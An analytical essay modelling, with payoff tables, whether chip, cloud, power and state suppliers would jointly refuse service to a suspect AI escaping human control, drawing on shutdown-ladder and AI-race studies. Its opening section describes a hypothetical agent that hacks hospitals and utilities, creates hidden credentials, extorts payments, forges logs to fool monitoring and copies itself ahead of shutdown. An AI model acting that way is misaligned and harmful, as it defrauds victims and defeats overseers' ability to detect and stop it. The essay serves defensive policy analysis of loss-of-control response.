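# Refusing service to a suspect AI: assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

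## Who would have to refuse, and the games that might describe their choice

An AI system needs chips, a building to house them, network connections and electricity. Firms supply these things, and governments permit them to. A *suspect AI* is a system that evidence suggests, but does not prove, is escaping or working against human control. A *supplier* is any party whose goods or permission the system needs to keep running. If such evidence emerged, each supplier would have to decide whether to *refuse*, which means withholding what the AI needs, or *serve*, which means continuing to provide it.

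Optimists think a suspect AI's suppliers are in an assurance game, in which each will refuse service if it trusts the others to do the same, because none wants to keep a dangerous machine running. Pessimists think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each supplier treats a rival's refusal as a business opportunity. Which game fits depends on who the suppliers are and what each stands to gain.

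### An agent that nobody can switch off by software

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case of moderate danger. A developer licenses one of its most advanced models to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which rents space to many tenants. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the machines it runs on.

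Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It begins extracting payments, which it labels consulting fees. Throughout, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The white paper places this case on a ladder of six responses, each costlier and less precise than the one before.

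| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, firm running the agent | The AI hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, cancelling credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
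| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | One missed path keeps the agent online, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent finds computing outside US jurisdiction |

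The first three rungs depend entirely on what private firms choose to do. At the fourth, a court can eventually overrule an unwilling operator. Only the last two rest on compulsion from the start, and Colgan and colleagues rate the sixth a weak backstop at best, because US law gives neither federal nor state officials a quick way to cut a data centre's power. In Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), the journalist Robinson Meyer pointed out that a court-ordered disconnection could therefore take long enough for the agent to copy itself. Early in such an incident, then, the suppliers' own decisions matter more than anything a government can order.

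The white paper gives four reasons the upper rungs might fail. The developer may be unable to act, or the AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Those are technical failures, which a theory of incentives does little to explain. But the developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or the people involved may not agree in time that the AI has crossed the line. These are failures of choice, and they can affect a cloud firm or a chipmaker as easily as a developer. The white paper adds that a capable AI could cause all four by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise shut it down.

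### What each supplier can withhold

A chipmaker can withhold its next delivery, but the chips it has already sold will keep working. Its refusal would therefore take effect over months, as the AI's operators failed to expand or to replace worn-out machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid operating licence. Whoever issued the licences could then stop chips already in use. The think tank also noted that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all of them, so joint action would still be needed, but earlier.

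A cloud firm or data-centre operator can refuse service fastest. Once it has decided to act, it can suspend an account, cancel credentials or turn off machines within minutes. Axios reported that when OpenAI's monitoring flags a dangerous agent, responders must pause it unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. Both are designed for an operator who wants the agent stopped, so they don't indicate how long a cloud firm would take to cut off a paying customer on disputed evidence. A powerful system would also run across many machines at once.

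Electricity is probably among the least decisive services to withhold, even though it looks like the most decisive. Data centres keep generators in case they lose grid power, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent occasions when backup power kept data centres running after such a loss. Grid operators now include this ability in their plans. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the US Energy Department had repeatedly authorised them to make data centres switch to their own generators during heat waves, six times since May for the operator PJM alone. If a utility refused to supply a suspect AI, the data centre running it could continue until its generators ran out of fuel.

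States refuse service mostly by withholding permission. A government can block chip exports, forbid firms on its territory to host the system, or go to court. It can also put pressure on the developer. For example, the German broadcaster DW described a US kill-switch proposal under which the AI company would disable or throttle a rogue system. That would do little about the Brown agent, whose developer has no control over it. A state can also provide service by letting the AI run on its territory after other states have expelled it.

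These levers work only while the AI still needs them. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that it needs all five to function at global scale, though some of them could be enough to keep it running locally. Refusal has to happen in what he describes as a short window, when a capable system has escaped its operators' control but has not yet built redundant copies and still relies on computing that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and order a shutdown.

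Within the window, a single refusal may achieve little. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a suspect AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it. An AI that loses one host can look for another. If it finds one, the supplier that refused has lost a customer and is still exposed to any harm the AI does.

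### Four payoffs and five games

In the simplest version, there are two suppliers, A and B, and service from either one is enough to keep the AI running. Each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Refusing counts as cooperation and serving as defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the four possible results for each supplier. Both get the *reward* if both refuse, and both get the *punishment* if both serve. If only one refuses, it gets the *sucker's payoff* and the one that serves gets the *temptation*. The temptation includes the *sole-server gain*, which is whatever a supplier earns by serving the AI when every other supplier refuses. It also includes that supplier's share of the danger from an AI that keeps running.

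How a supplier ranks these four results determines which game it is playing. In the tables below, 4 is a supplier's favorite result and 1 is its least favorite, and each cell lists A's ranking first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, temptation beats reward, reward beats punishment, and punishment beats the sucker's payoff:

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A serves | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

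If B refuses, A gets 4 by serving and 3 by refusing. If B serves, A gets 2 by serving and 1 by refusing. A therefore does better by serving, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both serve and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they could have had by refusing together. Mutual service is the only *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

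An assurance game, or stag hunt, needs only one change. The reward now beats the temptation:

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A serves | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to refuse if B refuses, but still does best to serve if B serves, so its choice depends entirely on what it expects B to do. There are two equilibria, and both suppliers prefer the one in which they refuse.

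Deadlock keeps the temptation on top but puts the punishment above the reward:

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A serves | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here both suppliers serve the AI, and neither regrets it. They may think it is harmless or that the business is worth the danger. Even if the public expects a disaster, the suppliers have no shared problem to solve.

Two other games might describe the choice. In chicken, the worst result for each supplier is that both serve the AI, so each wants at least one of them to refuse but prefers that the other do it. In harmony, each supplier does best by refusing, whatever the other does, so the AI loses its hosts without any agreement between them.

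### Where the games came from

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether real players would settle on the equilibrium. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The name first appeared in print in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

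The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, which describes hunters who can take a deer only if each keeps to his post, and one who runs off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigned payoffs of 3 for a hare whatever the others do, 4 for a share of the deer, and nothing for hunting deer alone. The game's other name, "assurance game", goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, whose paper *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), about how much a society should save, opened by comparing an "assurance problem" with an "isolation paradox".

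Rousseau's deserter goes home unharmed with his hare, and in the translation quoted by the John Templeton Foundation he "would have cared very little" about his companions' loss. A supplier that serves a suspect AI, however, is exposed to the danger it helps prolong. That exposure is the optimists' best reason for thinking that the reward could outrank the temptation.

### Why the label matters

In an assurance game, each supplier already wants to refuse if the others do, and lacks only confidence that they will. Shared evidence about the AI, a public announcement, or a way to see that the others have cut the connection can provide that confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same information doesn't help, because a supplier does better by serving the AI even when it knows its rival has refused. The suppliers then need enforcement, such as a penalty or binding promise that changes the payoffs.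 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites game theorists who hold that a true prisoner's dilemma, as it stands, has no solution for rational players.

Even in an assurance game, suppliers may not refuse. In Skyrms's version, a hunter who thinks his partner equally likely to hunt deer or hare can expect 2 from the deer and 3 from the hare, so he hunts hare. Game theorists call hare-hunting *risk dominant* here, meaning that it is the better bet for a party with no idea what the other will do. Universal refusal is less likely with more players. If one remaining host is enough to save the AI, and ten other suppliers each have an even chance of refusing, independently of one another, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. Suppliers would not really decide independently, since a public warning would reach all of them at once, but the warning would have to make universal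 refusal far more likely than this.

Repeated play can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table are amounts, and each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, the parties play two and a half rounds on average. Skyrms compares two strategies. One always defects, which here means serving. The other cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects for good. Two players using the second strategy get 3 a round, or 7.5 in all. A constant defector who meets one of them gets 4 once and then 2 a round, or 7 in all, so defecting is no longer the better choice against that partner. Two constant defectors get 5 each, while a player who tried cooperating with one would get only 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, with two equilibria, and the players need trust to cooperate. If the chance of another round drops below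 one half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Suppliers' choices partly resemble a repeated game. Chipmakers and cloud firms deal with one another for years, and a firm that served one suspect AI while the others refused could expect less help from them with the next. The resemblance weakens as the danger grows, because if serving the AI might end in a catastrophe, there may be no later round in which anyone could punish the supplier that served it.

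Little existing research addresses these questions about refusal. Gruetzemacher describes managing loss-of-control incidents, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI, as a nascent field whose most relevant work is about a year old. His framework leaves out geopolitics, and the Brown white paper leaves out international coordination. Most formal models of cooperation over AI concern the race to build it. Their payoff rankings and the basic conflict between private gain and shared danger also apply to refusal, but much else does not. A developer in that race cooperates by slowing its own work and hopes to own the finished system, whereas a supplier cooperates by giving up a customer, perhaps within the hour, and that customer may be able to bargain.

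## A worked model of two suppliers

Most published models describe a race, so the choice to refuse needs its own small model. The one below is an illustration, not a finding from the literature, and I chose its numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. As in the earlier tables, there are two suppliers, and either can keep the AI running without the other. But the outcomes now have amounts that depend on the evidence, instead of rankings from 1 to 4.

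### What each supplier gains and risks

The model has five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the AI is hostile, given the evidence so far.
- *q* is the chance that a hostile AI causes a catastrophe if anyone serves it.
- *L* is the supplier's own loss in a catastrophe.
- *b1* is the sole-server gain.
- *b2* is the smaller gain a supplier makes when both serve and have to share the business.

Multiplying *q*, *p* and *L* gives the expected loss, which is what a supplier loses on average if the AI keeps running. If both refuse, neither gains or risks anything. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them:

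| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0 | −*qpL* |
| A serves | *b1* − *qpL* | *b2* − *qpL* |

The gains cover everything a supplier gets by serving instead of refusing, including any breach-of-contract damages it avoids. The suppliers are identical, choose once and agree on *p*. The problem is harder if they see different evidence.

If B serves, the AI keeps running whatever A does, so A bears the same expected loss either way. That loss appears in both cells of the right-hand column and cancels out, so its size doesn't affect A's choice. A serves because serving earns it *b2*. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derived a similar "cancellation effect" for the race to build artificial general intelligence. If a catastrophe would ruin all the racers alike, its size doesn't affect when each one decides to deploy. But Tan assumes that the rival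 is already racing, which corresponds only to the right-hand column.

In the left-hand column, B refuses. A's choice then decides whether the AI runs at all, so A has to weigh *b1* against the whole expected loss. This is the only case in this version of the model where fear of the AI can change what a supplier does.

### The same suppliers in three different games

Let *L* be 100, *q* be 1, *b1* be 10 and *b2* be 4. The expected loss is then the same number as *p* in percent, and the payoffs to each supplier are as follows:

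| Chance that the AI is hostile | Both refuse | Serve alone | Refuse alone | Both serve | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 8 | −2 | 2 | Deadlock |
| 7% | 0 | 3 | −7 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | 0 | −2 | −12 | −8 | Assurance game |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −20 | −16 | Assurance game |

The game is deadlock when the expected loss is below *b2*, which here means *p* is below 4 percent. Both suppliers serve, and both do better than if both had refused. When the expected loss is between *b2* and *b1*, with *p* between 4 and 10 percent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each supplier still gains by serving alone, but both end up below zero if both serve. When the expected loss exceeds *b1*, with *p* above 10 percent, a supplier no longer gains by serving alone, and the game is an assurance game.

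Only the evidence available to the suppliers changes from one row to the next. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree about how suppliers behave and disagree only about *p*, or about how large the loss is compared with the profit. Race models have similar thresholds where one game becomes another. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), for example, two states move from a race to a game of trust as the harm from losing control rises. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is deadlock in any single round and becomes a social dilemma only when the players count the risk that builds up over many rounds.

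Between 4 and 5 percent, at the bottom of the prisoner's dilemma region, the two suppliers could do better for themselves than mutual refusal. At 4.5 percent, a supplier that serves alone gains 5.5 and the other loses 4.5, for a combined gain of 1. If they could split the money, they would rather have one of them serve than both refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" only when no such arrangement beats mutual cooperation, which in this example is the case from 5 percent upwards.

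The borders depend heavily on the other numbers. If each supplier's loss from a catastrophe, *L*, were 1,000 instead of 100, the assurance game would begin when *p* is 1 percent. If *L* stays at 100 but a hostile AI has only a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe, *p* would have to reach 100 percent before a supplier no longer gained by serving alone. So a supplier that accepts the evidence of hostility but doubts that the AI could do much damage may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

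### How much trust refusal needs

In the assurance region, A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to refuse. Call that chance *r*. If B refuses, then by refusing too A avoids the expected loss but gives up the sole-server gain, so it is better off by *qpL* − *b1*. If B serves, A's refusal prevents nothing and costs it *b2*. Refusing is therefore the better bet when

*r* × (*qpL* − *b1*) > (1 − *r*) × *b2*

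which rearranges to

*r* > *b2* / (*qpL* − *b1* + *b2*).

When *p* is just above the 10 percent border, A has to be almost certain that B will refuse. At 12 percent, the right-hand side is 4 divided by 6, so A has to be at least 67 percent sure. At 20 percent, it is 4 divided by 14, so 29 percent is enough. At 50 percent, A has to be only 9 percent sure.

If A doesn't know what B will do and treats the odds as even, *r* is one half. Refusal is then risk-dominant only if the expected loss exceeds *b1* plus *b2*, which in the example requires *p* to be above 14 percent. If *p* is between 10 and 14 percent, the suppliers are in an assurance game, but a supplier that knows nothing about the other still does better to serve.

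*b2* is the profit a supplier gives up if it refuses and the other doesn't. If the two would compete so hard for the AI's business that neither made any profit, *b2* would be zero. A supplier in the assurance region would then lose nothing by refusing, so any chance that the other would refuse too would be reason enough to refuse. If serving together were as profitable as serving alone, *b2* would be 10, and refusal would become risk-dominant only at 20 percent. In this respect, a market with room for several profitable hosts is worse than one with fierce competition.

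In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) studied how people actually play stag hunts by pooling data from eight earlier experiments and then running their own. They describe each game by the size of its "basin of attraction", the largest chance of the partner hunting hare at which hunting deer is still the better choice. In the supplier model, this is one minus the trust that refusal needs, so it is 33 percent when *p* is 12 percent and 71 percent when *p* is 20 percent.

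In the main part of the new experiment, undergraduates at Brown University played 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In one game with a basin of 33 percent, the share of students choosing deer fell from 44 percent in the first round to 10 percent in the last. In another, with a basin of 69 percent, it rose from 84 to 96 percent. Suppliers faced with a suspect AI may get only one attempt, so the first round is the closer comparison. If two suppliers behaved as those students did in the first round, both would refuse about 20 percent of the time in the game with the small basin and 71 percent in the other.

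The size of the basin doesn't fully determine whether people cooperate. In a game where deer was narrowly risk-dominant, one group of students ended up choosing deer more than 90 percent of the time, while another fell below 20 percent. When students played a single game instead of 16, cooperation could reach high levels even though hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to cooperate, but that cooperation becomes more common as the basin grows. Students playing for about $35 face a very different decision from a cloud firm with a large customer and a possible catastrophe to consider. But in both cases, cooperation in an assurance game probably can depend on how much players can doubt each other before cooperating stops being worthwhile, and groups facing the same payoffs can probably settle on opposite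 habits.

Refusal requires much more trust when there are more suppliers. In the earlier case of ten other suppliers, if a supplier earns *b2* whenever at least one other also serves, the formula still holds, but *r* is now the chance that all ten refuse. If they decide independently, each must be 88 percent likely to refuse when *p* is 20 percent, and 96 percent likely when *p* is 12 percent.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, worked out what group size does to risk dominance. In their game the safe choice pays a fixed amount whatever the others do. Take the case in which the risky choice pays 1 if everyone makes it and nothing otherwise. With two players, the safe choice is risk-dominant if it pays more than one half. With eleven players, their formula puts the border at about one sixth, and it keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. This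 uses the standard definition, due to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and rival definitions give different answers for more than two players. A supplier's "safe" choice is also less safe than theirs, because serving leaves it exposed to the AI. But the direction is the same, and it favors the pessimists even where they have the wrong game.

### One supplier with more to gain

Real suppliers are not identical. A struggling data-centre operator may need the AI's business far more than a large cloud firm does. Let *p* be 20 percent, where two identical suppliers would have needed only 29 percent confidence in each other, and raise B's sole-server gain from 10 to 30. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

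| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| A serves | −10, −20 | −16, −16 |

B now does better by serving, whatever A does. If A refuses, B makes 10 instead of nothing, and if A serves, B loses 16 instead of 20. A would still prefer to refuse if B did too. But if A knows B's payoffs, it can see that B will serve, and refusing would then raise A's loss from 16 to 20. So A serves as well. Each loses 16, though both would have preferred mutual refusal.

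The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma. Only one player has a reason to defect whatever the other does, and the second defects because it can predict what the first will do. A doesn't need to be certain that B will serve. With these numbers, A will serve if it thinks B is more than 71 percent likely to.

Any sole-server gain above 20 would have tempted B, and so would a small enough loss. If B stood to lose only 40 in a catastrophe, its expected loss would be 8, and the original gain of 10 would outweigh it. This matters for the optimists because the outcome depends on the supplier with the most to gain relative to what it could lose, not on how much the typical supplier fears a catastrophe. Adding suppliers makes it more likely that at least one would gain more from serving the AI than it expects to lose.

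The race model of Roussel and colleagues also has a region where unequal players choose differently, which they call "subversion". There, the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to overtake it. The leader can pause because it still has a good chance of winning. A supplier that refuses while another serves has no similar chance of coming out ahead, so it has a stronger reason to serve too.

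### If a second server adds to the danger

So far, we have assumed that the AI is equally dangerous with one host or two. That may be roughly right for an AI that needs little computing power and is already well hidden. But a second host could let it run more copies, and keep running if the first host cut it off. Suppose instead that a hostile AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with one host and is certain to cause one with two.

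The danger no longer cancels out when the other supplier serves, because a supplier that refuses now halves it. Going back to equal suppliers with gains of 10 and 4, these are the payoffs when *p* is 10 percent:

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| A serves | 5, −5 | −6, −6 |

This game is chicken, because each supplier wants to serve if the other refuses and to refuse if the other serves. In each of the two stable outcomes, one supplier takes the AI's business while the other stays out and bears the danger without earning anything. In a third equilibrium, each supplier independently refuses one time in six, so both refuse at once less than 3 percent of the time. Since the AI needs only one host, chicken is not much better than a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who wants the AI switched off.

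At 30 percent the picture is very different:

| | B refuses | B serves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −15, −5 |
| A serves | −5, −15 | −26, −26 |

This is harmony, so refusal needs no trust, no announcement and no way to check what the other has done.

With these numbers, the suppliers are in deadlock when *p* is below 4 percent, a prisoner's dilemma from 4 to 8, chicken from 8 to 20, and harmony above 20. There is no longer an assurance game at any value of *p*. One exists only if the danger the second server adds, as a fraction of the danger from the first, is less than *b2*/*b1*, which is 40 percent here. For instance, if one server makes a catastrophe 90 percent likely and two make it certain, the suppliers are in an assurance game when *p* is between about 11 and 40 percent, and in harmony above 40.

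Whether suppliers refuse therefore depends partly on how much an extra host would help the AI. If it would help a lot, strong evidence of hostility could lead each supplier to refuse without relying on the others to do the same. But if one host gives the AI everything it needs, each supplier must still trust the others to refuse, even with the same evidence.

### Whose loss counts

*L* is the loss to the supplier making the choice, not the total harm a catastrophe would cause. Using the total would make suppliers look far more willing to refuse than they are.

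Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the two suppliers 100 and everyone else 10,000, and let *q* again be 1 whether one supplier serves or both do. When *p* is 1 percent and both serve, each supplier gains 4 and has an expected loss of 1. The game is a deadlock, in which both serve and both prefer this to both refusing. But the expected loss to everyone together is 102, for a combined profit of 8. If the suppliers' profit is the only benefit, society would want them to refuse once *p* passed about 0.1 percent, but each supplier has a reason to serve, whatever the other does, until *p* reaches 10 percent.

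The Brown University agent fits this pattern. Most of the damage falls on the organisations it attacks and the people they serve, while the owner of the data centre where it runs might lose very little.

Economists have found the same gap in other decisions about AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how widely to deploy a capable AI that could suffer a security breach. If outsiders lose *e* times as much as the firm does, the damage to society is 1 + *e* times what the firm takes into account, so the firm may deploy the AI more widely than society would want. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a similar difference of interest, but its developers are also more optimistic than the public about how harmful their product will be. A supplier that shared this optimism might put *p* at 8 percent when outsiders put it at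 12, and therefore conclude that it faced a prisoner's dilemma when outsiders thought it faced an assurance game.

Suppliers also overlook the harm they do to one another. In the earlier example with *p* at 7 percent, a supplier that serves alone gains 3, and the one that refused loses 7. Tan notes that in a two-player race the total loss from ruin is twice what either player counts, so even players who fully account for their own ruin deploy too early. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, extends the idea to a whole market. Investors in his model allow for their own exposure to a common AI disaster but treat its probability as fixed, because each is too small to change it. In the simplest version of his economy, they can install so much AI capacity that a small coordinated cut would leave people better off, although with two sectors the result can reverse.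 His investors choose how much to build, not whether to cut off a suspect system, but a small supplier among many would have the same reason to think its own choice made no difference.

Liability could in principle close the gap. If courts made suppliers pay for the harm to outsiders, that harm would become part of *L*, but only up to the amount the firm could pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes people and firms that cause more harm than their assets and insurance can cover, and a catastrophic AI would be an extreme case. In the model, a cap on *L* can rule out an assurance game altogether. A firm with 8 to lose and a sole-server gain of 10 would do better financially by serving even if *p* and *q* were both 100 percent, meaning that it knew the AI was hostile and would cause a catastrophe. The people running the firm might decide otherwise, since they could lose more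 than the firm's money.

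## The case for an assurance game: shared fear

The optimists' case starts from the fact that a bad enough catastrophe could kill the people who run a supplier, whatever the law says about the firm's liability. If a hostile AI killed or overpowered everyone, the supplier that kept it running would suffer the same fate as those that refused, and the money it had earned would be worthless. Nobody who understood this would want to be the AI's last host. If each supplier knew that the others understood it too, each could refuse without worrying that a rival would take over the account.

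In terms of the supplier model, optimists think the expected loss from a hostile AI is greater than the sole-server gain, so the reward exceeds the temptation. They have mostly made this argument about the race to build *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms humans at almost every cognitive task.

### How a reason to race becomes a reason to stop

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence by accepting two assumptions made by people who want one. The first is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over all the others. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but ask what else would follow if both were true.

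One consequence is a higher risk of war. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres and chip factories before America could finish. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then America would have no race to win. America might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely for something so large. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety.

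Another consequence is a greater danger of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is in general, but they argue that an AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. They also argue that only very rapid progress would give one state a decisive lead, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid progress would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

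Finally, even a superintelligence that obeyed its operators would concentrate power. The company or officials in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

These dangers make a race look terrible, but in an assurance game each state must also prefer joint restraint to building *alone*. War and loss of control would threaten a sole builder too, so they are reasons for that preference. Concentrated power is a weaker reason, because it would harm most citizens of the winning state, but the leaders who ended up with the power might see it as a gain.

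Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it holds back alone. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first. Read in the usual order, it shows a harmony game, in which holding back is better whatever the other state does.

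They infer that verification could make an agreement work even if it were far from perfect. The confidence a state needs depends on how much better joint restraint is than building alone. They say instead that it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, which isn't quite right. If building alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the payoffs in the two equilibria would still be 10 and 1, but each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other's restraint.

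Another of their examples shows how fear can push a state to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders think a superintelligence they built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which they consider as disastrous as losing control of their own, whether or not China can control it. Leaders who put survival first will build, because they think holding back is twice as risky. Shared fear produces restraint only if each side expects its own restraint to reduce the danger.

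### How likely doom has to be

The philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, worked out how high the risk must be before restraint becomes an equilibrium. In his model, each of two sides can pause or build. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that wins the race to build a superintelligence and keeps control of it gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *p*, both sides lose *D*, for doom.

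If both build, each is equally likely to win. The possible gain and loss from the contest cancel out on average, so only the expected loss from doom remains. These are A's payoffs:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0 | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| A builds | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −*pD* |

If B builds, A does better to build too, because the danger is the same and A at least has a chance of winning. This is true unless doom is certain. If B pauses, A does better to pause when the expected loss from doom exceeds the expected prize:

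*pD* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *D*) > *W*, and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and an assurance game above it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, *D* equals 9*W* and the crossover is *W*/10*W*, or 10 percent. With *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, building alone at a 5 percent risk has an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than pausing. At a 20 percent risk, the expected payoff is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is worse. If doom is 99 times as bad, the crossover falls to 1 percent.

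Papenhausen thinks many of the people in charge already believe the risk is high enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Papenhausen claims only that restraint is compatible with their incentives, and leaves politics and personalities aside.

Above the crossover, each side still needs to trust the other, as in the supplier model. When *D* is 9*W* and *p* is 12 percent, A has to be at least 81 percent sure that B will pause. When *p* is 20 percent, A has to be at least 44 percent sure. If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or build, pausing is the better bet only when *p* is above 18 percent.

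Roussel and colleagues set a lower threshold for restraint than Papenhausen does. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A joint pause then becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, provided that the two states are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly certain that superintelligence is possible. At the same risk, Papenhausen's formula requires a catastrophe to be 5.7 times as bad. The thresholds differ mostly because pausing means giving up the prize in Papenhausen's model, while in Roussel and colleagues' model two states that pause to work on safety still have an even chance of winning later. Papenhausen's model is closer to refusal, since a supplier that cuts off a customer usually can't expect to earn the same money from it later.

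### Could restraint need odds above 50 percent?

Papenhausen was responding to Hunter Ash, who describes himself as about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone could be. Ash had argued earlier in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. Nuclear weapons can deter a country's enemies without being used, but people who fear superintelligence think building it is the same as using it. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it. Ash concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

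Papenhausen replied that the crossover reaches 50 percent only when *D* equals *W*, meaning doom is only as bad as winning is good. He also noted that the cost of losing the race doesn't appear in the formula. The crossover depends on whether A would build if B paused, and A can't lose to B while B is paused. So fear of losing, however strong, can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

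He added that mutually assured destruction is itself a stag hunt if striking first weakens the enemy's retaliation. In his example, each country gets 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it strikes alone and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike, and −5 if only the enemy strikes. Each would rather not attack a peaceful enemy, but would strike if it expected an attack. The nuclear peace that Ash considers stable therefore also depends on trust.

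Still, Ash's worry affects how much A must trust B before pausing. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and *D* stays at 9*W*, the crossover is still 10 percent. But at a 20 percent risk of doom, A now has to be 62 percent sure that B will pause, instead of 44 percent. The possibility of a secret project makes it harder for A to be that sure. Papenhausen is right about which game the two sides are playing, and Ash has identified a good reason they might fail to cooperate.

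One commenter on the post questioned whether *D* exceeds *W* by so much. Winning might let one side use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own ends, which could be at least as good as doom would be bad. A leader who got superintelligence quickly might also escape death from old age. If winning were three times as good as doom is bad, the crossover would be 75 percent, which is close to what Ash had in mind. Papenhausen answered that most government decision-makers don't consider life extension when they think about AI, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected government officials to consider it as soon as they took the danger seriously, since both ideas follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

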